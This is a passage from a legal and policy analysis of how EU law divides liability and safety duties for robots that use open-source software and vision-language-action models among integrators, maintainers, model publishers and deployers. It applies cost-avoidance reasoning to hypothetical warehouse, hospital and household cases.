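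Employer immunity in Germany can also reduce the worker's claim against the integrator. When an immune employer shares responsibility for an accident, German courts normally deduct its share from what an outside party owes the victim. In the earlier example, the deployer bore 30% of the responsibility, so the €20,000 for pain and suffering would fall to €14,000. This is hard to reconcile with Article 13 of the PLD, which does not allow a third party's fault to reduce the compensation, and a court may have to decide which rule prevails.

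French law becomes less certain when an attacker takes control of the robot. In 1941, the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, held that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its keeper, because the thief had its use, direction and control. The warehouse could likewise argue that an intruder who steers the arm over the network has become its keeper. The visitor would then have to prove that the warehouse was at fault, for instance by ignoring a security update. The warehouse might also argue that it never controlled the VLA's weights. Since a 1956 case about an exploding oxygen cylinder, French courts have sometimes distinguished between the keeper of a thing's internal structure and the keeper of its behaviour.

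### The warehouse

If researchers find a security flaw in the volunteer's planner, the warehouse will probably learn of it from the integrator, which has to search its software lists and warn customers about attacks. The warehouse is unlikely to discover the flaw itself, because the integrator does not have to give it the list of components, so it may not know that its robots contain the planner.

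The bug that makes the planner skip thin objects is harder to detect, and the CRA does not require a warning about it. The first person to notice will probably be a worker who sees the arm pass too close. Workers must report serious and immediate dangers to their employer, which must then review its risk assessment. But neither workplace directive requires the employer to tell the integrator. The employer's compulsory list of accidents covers only those that keep someone off work for more than three working days, so a near miss does not appear on it.

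Suppose the bug causes a near miss once in 2 million picks, and each robot makes 2,000 picks a day. A warehouse with ten robots has one about every 100 days, and its staff may think it was bad luck. Across all 800 of the integrator's robots, there are about four every five days, which would be an obvious pattern if the warehouses reported them. The integrator could require these reports in its sales contract or collect the monitor's stop records itself, within the limits of data protection law. If it did neither, the volunteer who could fix the bug would probably not hear about it until someone was hurt.

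### The hospital that delays an update

Imagine a surgical robot that uses an open-source image library to prepare camera images for the model that recognises tissue. In March 2029, the robot's maker warns hospitals that a malformed image can freeze the instruments, and supplies an update. One hospital postpones the update until May because its operating theatres are fully booked and staff must test every instrument after installing it. In April, an intruder on the hospital network exploits the flaw, and the frozen instruments injure a patient.

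The maker noticed the unsafe component, and the hospital knew about it for weeks. The CRA did not apply because it excludes medical devices. Under medical-device law, the maker must monitor its robots after sale, report serious incidents to the authorities and inform users about corrective action. The hospital probably comes under the *NIS2 Directive*, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, which covers medium-sized and large healthcare providers. The directive requires them to manage vulnerabilities and send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

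If Article 26 applies and the instructions require prompt updates, the hospital has also broken its duty to follow them. The duty to suspend use does not clearly apply, because it concerns risks that arise when the deployer uses the system in accordance with the instructions, and this hospital did not. The duty to report the serious incident applies either way.

Delaying an update is not always careless, because an update can slow a robot down or change how it moves, and testing it before an operation also protects patients. The hospital could have disconnected the robot from the network until May, if the robot works without a connection. A German court would probably treat a known flaw with an available fix as a risk that the hospital could control, and so presume an error unless the hospital proved otherwise. A French public hospital would probably be liable even if it had a good reason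 for waiting, although it could try to recover the money from the maker.

### The household

A family that uses a robot to tidy its home is not a deployer under the AI Act, so it need not oversee the robot, keep logs or report accidents. Someone who uses the robot professionally, such as a childminder who looks after children at home, is a deployer. Directive 89/391 does not cover a cleaner whom the family employs, because its definition of a worker excludes domestic servants, although national law may protect them. A home-care company that sends a carer to the family is an ordinary employer and must consider the robot in its risk assessment, even though it cannot inspect the software.

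The family's liability depends on where it lives. If the robot's arm hits a neighbour's child, a French family is liable as the robot's keeper even if it installed every update, and its home insurance will usually pay. In Germany, the child's family would have to show that the family using the robot was careless, for example by leaving a toddler alone with it when the manual warned against this. In either country, the child can also claim against the manufacturer under the PLD.

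The household is unlikely to notice that a free component has become unsafe. The CRA partly addresses this for security flaws by requiring automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, with a way to switch them off. A recital exempts industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations, so the family's robot may receive a repaired planner weeks before the warehouse's robots. Where technically feasible, the manufacturer must also display a notice when support ends. The family may keep using the robot after that, and nobody is required to check it.

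A safety bug that attackers cannot exploit would probably be discovered only through complaints. Under the EU's *General Product Safety Regulation*, manufacturers of consumer products must report serious accidents through an official portal, but they can report only the accidents they hear about. A parent who sees a robot's arm swing past a child's head may switch the robot off without telling anyone.

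## Which division of duties produces safer robots

The people who notice a robot's dangerous movements often cannot repair its software. EU law places most duties on the integrator. Whether this makes robots safer depends on what the integrator can find out and change, and on whether someone else could do it better.

### Four conditions

A safety duty achieves little unless the person who bears it meets four conditions:

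- They can detect the hazard before it hurts someone.
- They can change what causes it, or at least keep it from reaching people.
- Authorities and injured people can find them and make them pay.
- They leave a record from which others can work out what happened.

A duty can fail if even one condition is not met. A supervisor who notices every near miss but is not allowed to change the software can only stop the robot. An integrator with perfect logs but no money cannot compensate anyone for an accident, even if it can explain the cause. Without a record, a firm may pay for a broken wrist without learning which version of the model caused it, so the next robot may make the same movement.

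### The cheapest cost avoider

Lawyers and economists often ask who could have prevented an accident most cheaply. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the cheapest cost avoider, a term he defined in his 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972; Spanish version, *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*) turned the idea into a test for courts.

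Calabresi and Hirschoff start from the American judge Learned Hand's formula, under which a defendant is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than P × L, where P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. The court does this calculation itself. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the court only decides which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party bears the cost of accidents and decides which precautions are worth the money. In a robot case, the court would not have to decide whether a better VLA would have been worth its price.

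The planner that overlooks forearms shows how this works. In the earlier example, the bug causes 0.8 near misses a day across 800 robots, or about 240 in 300 working days. Assume that one such movement in a hundred hits someone and causes losses of €60,000. The bug then costs €144,000 a year. Three parties could do something about it, at costs that are also assumptions:

- The 80 warehouses, with ten robots each, could each spend €5,000 a year on extra supervision. This would cost €400,000, more than the accidents.
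- The integrator's engineers, who did not write the planner, could repair it for €8,000.
- The volunteer could repair it in two days, worth €1,000.

The volunteer can repair the bug most cheaply but does not know about the accidents. Calabresi and Hirschoff recognise that the party best placed to judge is not always the one best placed to act, and that a court then has to weigh their advantages against each other. Here the integrator can collect reports from all 80 warehouses, compare the costs and pay the volunteer €1,000 to repair the bug. The law can therefore get the cheapest repair by making the integrator pay for the injuries, without placing any duty on the volunteer.

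Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that the cost of a precaution must be spread over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 for each. A repair to the public version of the planner also protects other firms' robots, which makes it even better value for society. But the integrator saves nothing when a competitor's robot avoids an accident, so it may spend too little on the planner.

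The choice of rule also decides who pays for accidents that nobody can prevent at a reasonable cost. Under Hand's formula, victims such as workers bear these losses, because nobody was negligent. Under the PLD, the integrator bears them if the robot was defective, and can recover the money from the robot's buyers through the price. Some rare errors of a VLA may be of this kind, so the choice of rule may not make them any rarer.

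### The case for the integrator

The argument for placing nearly everything on the integrator rests on four premises:

1. It knows how customers will use the robot.
2. It can choose and test the components.
3. It can insure itself.
4. Its money or its contracts will improve the free components it depends on.

#### Knowing the use

An integrator that measures the aisles and blind corners before delivery knows more about the robot's use than any maintainer or model publisher. That knowledge becomes outdated when the deployer moves the shelves or hires new staff. An integrator that sells a standard robot through dealers may never see the building.

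*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) makes a similar criticism of the AI Act. It argues that the Act assumes stable risks after deployment and clearly separated roles, and that disclosure duties do not solve the problem of responsibility shared among many parties. The paper is about AI agents, which mostly act through software, but the criticism also applies to a robot that a warehouse has retrained.

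The first premise therefore holds for uses that the integrator can foresee when the robot is sold. After the sale, it holds only if the robot keeps sending back information, such as how often and where the monitor had to stop the arm.

#### Choosing and testing components

An integrator can read open-source code, test it with attacks and fix the flaws it finds, which it could not fully do with a closed component. But many firms do not use this opportunity. *2026 CRA Awareness and Readiness* (Lawson, 2026), a Linux Foundation survey of about 200 manufacturers, found that only 34% regularly assess the security of their open-source components and 32% produce a software bill of materials (SBOM) for every product. The survey reached manufacturers largely through the foundation's subscribers, partner communities and social media, so firms outside these circles may well do less.

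Model weights are harder to fix, because further training can break movements that used to be correct. The integrator can make the robot safer than its VLA model by imposing external limits, but only against hazards that the monitor recognises.

The integrator may not get much help from the publisher either. For a machine, no publisher has to sign an agreement under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, and for other robots, publishers are exempt under many open licences. Even where the duty applies, Schnurr notes, an integrator cannot make an agreement with a supplier it cannot identify, or one that does not know where its model ended up. This can easily happen if a VLA builds on another firm's vision-language model.

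Small integrators have the most difficulty. In Lawson's survey, 62% of small and medium-sized firms relied on open source for more than three quarters of their products, compared with 35% of larger ones, and 55% knew little or nothing about the CRA. The firms with the smallest security teams thus have the most open-source components to check. A company of eight people that builds robots for bakeries can hardly assess a VLA as thoroughly as a large manufacturer can.

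A small integrator should not be held to a lower standard, because its robot can break a bakery worker's wrist just as easily. It can choose a simpler robot, use fewer components or buy supported software. If it can do none of these, the duty may keep its robot off the market. That reduces choice but also keeps an untested robot away from people.

#### Insurance and assets

The integrator can spread the cost of accidents over all its customers. Some firms already plan to pass on the cost of the CRA this way. In Lawson's survey, 40% of manufacturers expected to raise their prices because of it, and those that had decided planned an average increase of 4%, which would add €2,000 to the price of a €50,000 robot. The integrator could include an insurance premium in the price in the same way.

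However, the PLD does not require manufacturers to have insurance. A German limited company needs only €25,000 in share capital, less than half of the €60,000 claim in the broken-wrist example. If one faulty VLA version reaches 800 robots on the same day and they break ten workers' wrists before the integrator withdraws it, the claims come to €600,000, and a small firm could become insolvent before all the workers have filed.

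Compulsory insurance, which car owners already need, would close most of this gap. Insurers might also ask for test results before covering a robot, which would give small integrators a reason to test. An insurer that cannot judge a VLA might refuse to cover it or charge a premium that no small firm can afford, so legislators would have to make sure cover is available.

#### Improving the free components

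The fourth premise is the weakest at present. Schoo, Kroker and colleagues (2026), in *Anerkennung und Besserstellung von Open-Source-Software-Stewards*, a policy brief from the German Informatics Society, cite a survey in which about 73% of German companies used open source but only about half helped to develop it. In Lawson's survey, half of manufacturers wait for open-source projects to fix security flaws, and another 23% repair the component internally. A fifth had already decided not to contribute fixes in future. The share still undecided is unclear, because Lawson gives 59% in the text and 39% in a chart.

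In theory, firms save money by contributing their changes instead of maintaining private versions, but the saving depends on their size. Maintaining private versions costs an average of $258,000 per release cycle. According to Lawson, organisations with more than 5,000 employees spend $557,600, while those with fewer than 250 spend $7,350. A robot maker with 40 employees would probably save too little to change its behaviour.

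From December 2027, the CRA will require firms to share their security fixes, so these figures may improve. But a volunteer who receives fixes from forty companies still has to review them and adapt the planner to each new ROS 2 release. Nobody has to pay for that work, and every integrator benefits if a competitor does. On the conference panel that Alden reported, Bursell said a company whose product relies on a project should help develop it or at least pay for its support.

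In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that sold subscriptions and passed part of the income on to maintainers, about 60% of maintainers said they were unpaid. Those who were paid were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. Lawson reports that, across 12,863 open-source projects, the number of contributing organisations strongly predicts how secure a project is. Well-run projects also attract more money and contributors, so neither result proves that money makes code safer. Still, a maintainer who is paid for one day a week can do reviews that an unpaid one has to skip.

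### Buying support

An integrator can also pay a company to maintain the open-source software in its robots. Canonical does this for ROS packages. Apex.AI sells a version of ROS 2 that it reworked for safety-related systems. In 2021 the testing organisation TÜV Nord certified that version under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars.

Such a vendor meets all four conditions for the software it sells. It can find and fix flaws, is normally liable as the manufacturer of a component, has to document its work, and can commit to support for longer than a volunteer can. Harald Fischer of Balena, which makes software for managing connected devices, says in Lawson's report that these devices often need seven to ten years of security support.

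Supported versions usually cover only the core of ROS 2 and some common packages, so they may leave out the volunteer's planner. A certificate for use in cars does not show that the software suits a warehouse robot, so the integrator has to justify that itself. The integrator pays the vendor, which may not pass any of the money on to the people who wrote the original software. No vendor can examine a VLA's weights the way a testing organisation examines source code, so a support contract for a VLA would mostly cover help and new versions.

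### Four hazards, role by role

The table applies the four conditions to four hazards. The first is a memory bug in the ROS 2 message code. The program writes an oversized message past the space set aside for it, so an attacker can crash the robot or run their own code on it. The second is a wrong movement by the VLA. The third is that many robots lack an available security patch. The fourth is that the robot still uses the old map after the warehouse has moved its shelves. The table omits roles that have almost no influence on a hazard.

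| Hazard | Role | Can detect it? | Can change it? | Has to pay? | Leaves a record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bug | Maintainers | Yes | Yes, for everyone | No | Yes, public version history |
| Memory bug | Integrator | Yes, by testing | Yes, in its own robots | Yes, if solvent | Yes |
| Memory bug | Deployer | No | Only by isolating the robot | Depends on national law | Partly |
| Wrong movement | Model publisher | Partly, in its own tests | Partly, by retraining | Only if it supplied the model commercially | Partly |
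| Wrong movement | Integrator | Partly, rare errors escape tests | Partly, with outside limits | Yes, if solvent | Yes, if the robot logs it |
| Wrong movement | Deployer | Partly, after near misses | Only by stopping the robot | Depends on national law | Partly |
| Missing patch | Maintainers | No | No, they can only publish the patch | No | Yes, date of the patch |
| Missing patch | Integrator | Yes, if robots report their version | Partly, customers may have to install it | Yes, unless installation was beyond its control | Yes |
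| Missing patch | Deployer | Yes, after a warning | Yes | Depends on national law | Partly |
| Outdated map | Integrator | Only if the robot compares map and surroundings | Partly, through the design | Yes, if the robot was defective | Yes, if the robot logs it |
| Outdated map | Deployer | Yes | Yes | Depends on national law | Partly |

Adding up the answers would be misleading, because a single "no" can make the others irrelevant. The maintainers are the best people to repair the memory bug, but requiring them to pay for its consequences would still be a mistake. Most of them have no money to pay with, and they would probably stop publishing.

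The integrator is the only role without a plain "no" for any hazard, which is a good reason to make it responsible first. However, for the wrong movement, it lacks knowledge that the publisher may have, and the deployer is better placed to deal with the missing patch and the outdated map. For the memory bug, the integrator can do everything necessary in its own robots, but forty others would have to do the same in theirs, while one repair by the maintainers would be enough.

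The memory bug may also become more common in practice. Lawson reports that published vulnerabilities in more than 14,000 open-source projects rose by 394% in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, and suggests AI-based analysis as one possible cause. If AI makes flaws easy to find, the speed of repairs will depend mainly on how much time maintainers have to review and release them.

### Duties for companies that sell robot models

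Companies that earn money from VLAs could be required to tell robot makers what they know about these models. This might include the lighting and camera positions at which a model starts to fail, what changed between versions, and any flaws discovered later.

Testing a shared model once can cost less than having every integrator test it. Suppose a thorough test campaign costs the publisher €200,000 and 2,000 robots use the model, which comes to €100 per robot. If forty integrators each ran their own €50,000 campaign, they would spend €2 million in total and repeat much of each other's work.

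Publishers can object that their tests are a poor guide to how a robot will perform in a particular warehouse. An integrator that mounts the camera 10 centimetres lower and fine-tunes the model has created a system the publisher never tested. Publishers might also respond to new duties by no longer releasing models openly, and integrators would then lose access to weights they can now test freely.

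Both points are good reasons to limit the duty to sharing information, and to companies that supply models commercially. A publisher that already knows its model fails in glare can easily say so. Schnurr, writing about the AI Act, suggests that suppliers could protect their secrets by publishing general information, sharing sensitive test results only with the firm that needs them, and showing the most confidential material to an authority or a trusted third party. The same arrangement would work for robot models. The integrator would still have to run its own tests, but it could start with the failures the supplier had reported.

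The duty would not cover every publisher. A university that releases a VLA for free would be outside its scope, and so might a company that gives its model away to sell robots. The integrator would then have to rely on its own tests and whatever the publisher chooses to disclose. The duty would also require new legislation, since the Commission can hardly create it through its delegated acts on machinery.

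### Funded stewards and paid attestations

The second alternative is to pay the people who can repair shared code. Foundations could employ maintainers, and robot makers could buy security attestations that help fund the project, as Giacomoni proposes.

Stewards need funding. Half of the 28 stewards who answered Lawson's survey named financial support among the things their projects most need to meet the CRA, and 39% named legal help, though shares from so few responses are rough. Schoo and colleagues criticise the lack of any compensation scheme for stewards and propose tax advantages and limits on liability. They overstate the legal burden by assuming that stewards must repair flaws on time, which Article 24 of the CRA does not require. This weakens their legal argument but strengthens the practical one, since without funding perhaps nobody will make the repairs.

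In June, the European Commission's *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026) announced public support for the upkeep of essential components through an "Open Source Maintenance Instrument". It also plans a European capacity to fork projects (continue them separately), which could help when a volunteer stops maintaining one. The strategy lists operating systems for robots among the areas where the EU could develop more open source. The Commission also wants to speed up attestations.

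According to *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), a statement by the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), the EU aims to mobilise €2 billion over seven years for all measures in the strategy. That is a modest sum, about €286 million a year, or 0.1% of the €264 billion that the EU spends each year, mostly on proprietary software and services. FSFE criticises the lack of concrete goals, milestones and secure funding. In its *Annexes to the Communication on European Tech Sovereignty* (2026), the European Commission promises to measure what share of critical components receives support, but sets no target for it.

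Earlier programmes show the difference between starting a project and maintaining it. The EU's Next Generation Internet initiative spent about €190 million on more than 1,700 projects, an average of roughly €110,000 each. According to the annexes, 74% of the projects continued after their first funding, but only 32% obtained more money. The Commission admits that the €800 million it has allocated to open source in the current budget lacks a focus on long-term sustainability. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had asked for a European fund for ongoing maintenance and considers the new instrument an answer to that request.

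Organisations also disagree about who should distribute the money. The Eclipse Foundation's *Europe Chooses Open Source* warns against routing support through a single new institution and recommends building on existing foundations. Eclipse is one of those foundations and would benefit, but it reasonably argues that a single institution would create the dependence the EU wants to avoid.

Public funding pays maintainers, who can find and fix flaws but have no reason to do so on a robot maker's schedule. It does not replace the integrator's duties, and the integrator still has to compensate the injured worker. The main objection is that public money would pay for work that profitable robot makers should fund, and that nobody could hold the recipients to account because authorities cannot fine stewards. But public funding is most useful where every firm waits for another to pay. If forty robot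 makers each contributed €2,000 a year to the planner, they would raise €80,000, enough for roughly one full-time developer in much of Europe. A fund or a joint attestation could collect such sums where forty separate negotiations would fail.

Funding works best for code that many firms share, such as ROS 2 or Linux. The Commission wants to support essential components, and a motion planner with a few dozen commercial users will probably not qualify. Attestations do not help much with a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because a project can show that it handles vulnerabilities well even if its maintainers do not know when the model will make a robot reach too far.

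### Stricter liability for deployers

The third alternative is to make businesses that use robots liable without fault, as the keeper of a thing already is in France. These businesses decide whether to install a patch, when to update the map and who may walk through the aisle. Under Germany's fault-based rules, a visitor injured by an unpatched robot could go uncompensated, because the integrator may escape liability if it offered the patch in time.

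Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) warn in *Law at the Speed of AI* that strict liability for those who deploy AI agents, a term that in their paper includes robots, would discourage use if firms had no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a technical system that links each agent to a legally responsible person, so they have an interest in stressing the problem. But the concern is real for a warehouse operator with ten robots, who cannot judge how often a VLA will fail.

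French companies use tens of thousands of industrial robots under a rule that makes keepers liable without fault, which suggests that the risk is manageable for ordinary robots. Car keepers are also liable without fault in many countries and must have insurance. Neither example shows that the risk is manageable for robots that run a vision-language-action (VLA) model, because insurers have long accident records for cars and almost none for VLAs.

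A second objection is that the deployer would pay for errors it could neither foresee nor prevent. The law could let it recover the money from the integrator if the VLA caused the error, but every such claim also costs money. Calabresi and Hirschoff include the cost of shifting losses between parties among the factors that determine which rule works best in practice. Strict liability is therefore easier to justify for missing patches and outdated maps, which the deployer controls, than for wrong movements. It should also apply only to businesses, because a family cannot assess a household robot.

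Stricter liability could also lead deployers to record less. A warehouse that has to pay for every injury has a reason not to write down near misses, since a lawyer could use the list against it. The volunteer and the integrator would then learn even less about the forearm bug than they do now. Legislators could counter this by requiring businesses to log near misses and letting courts presume that a missing log would have supported the injured person's claim.
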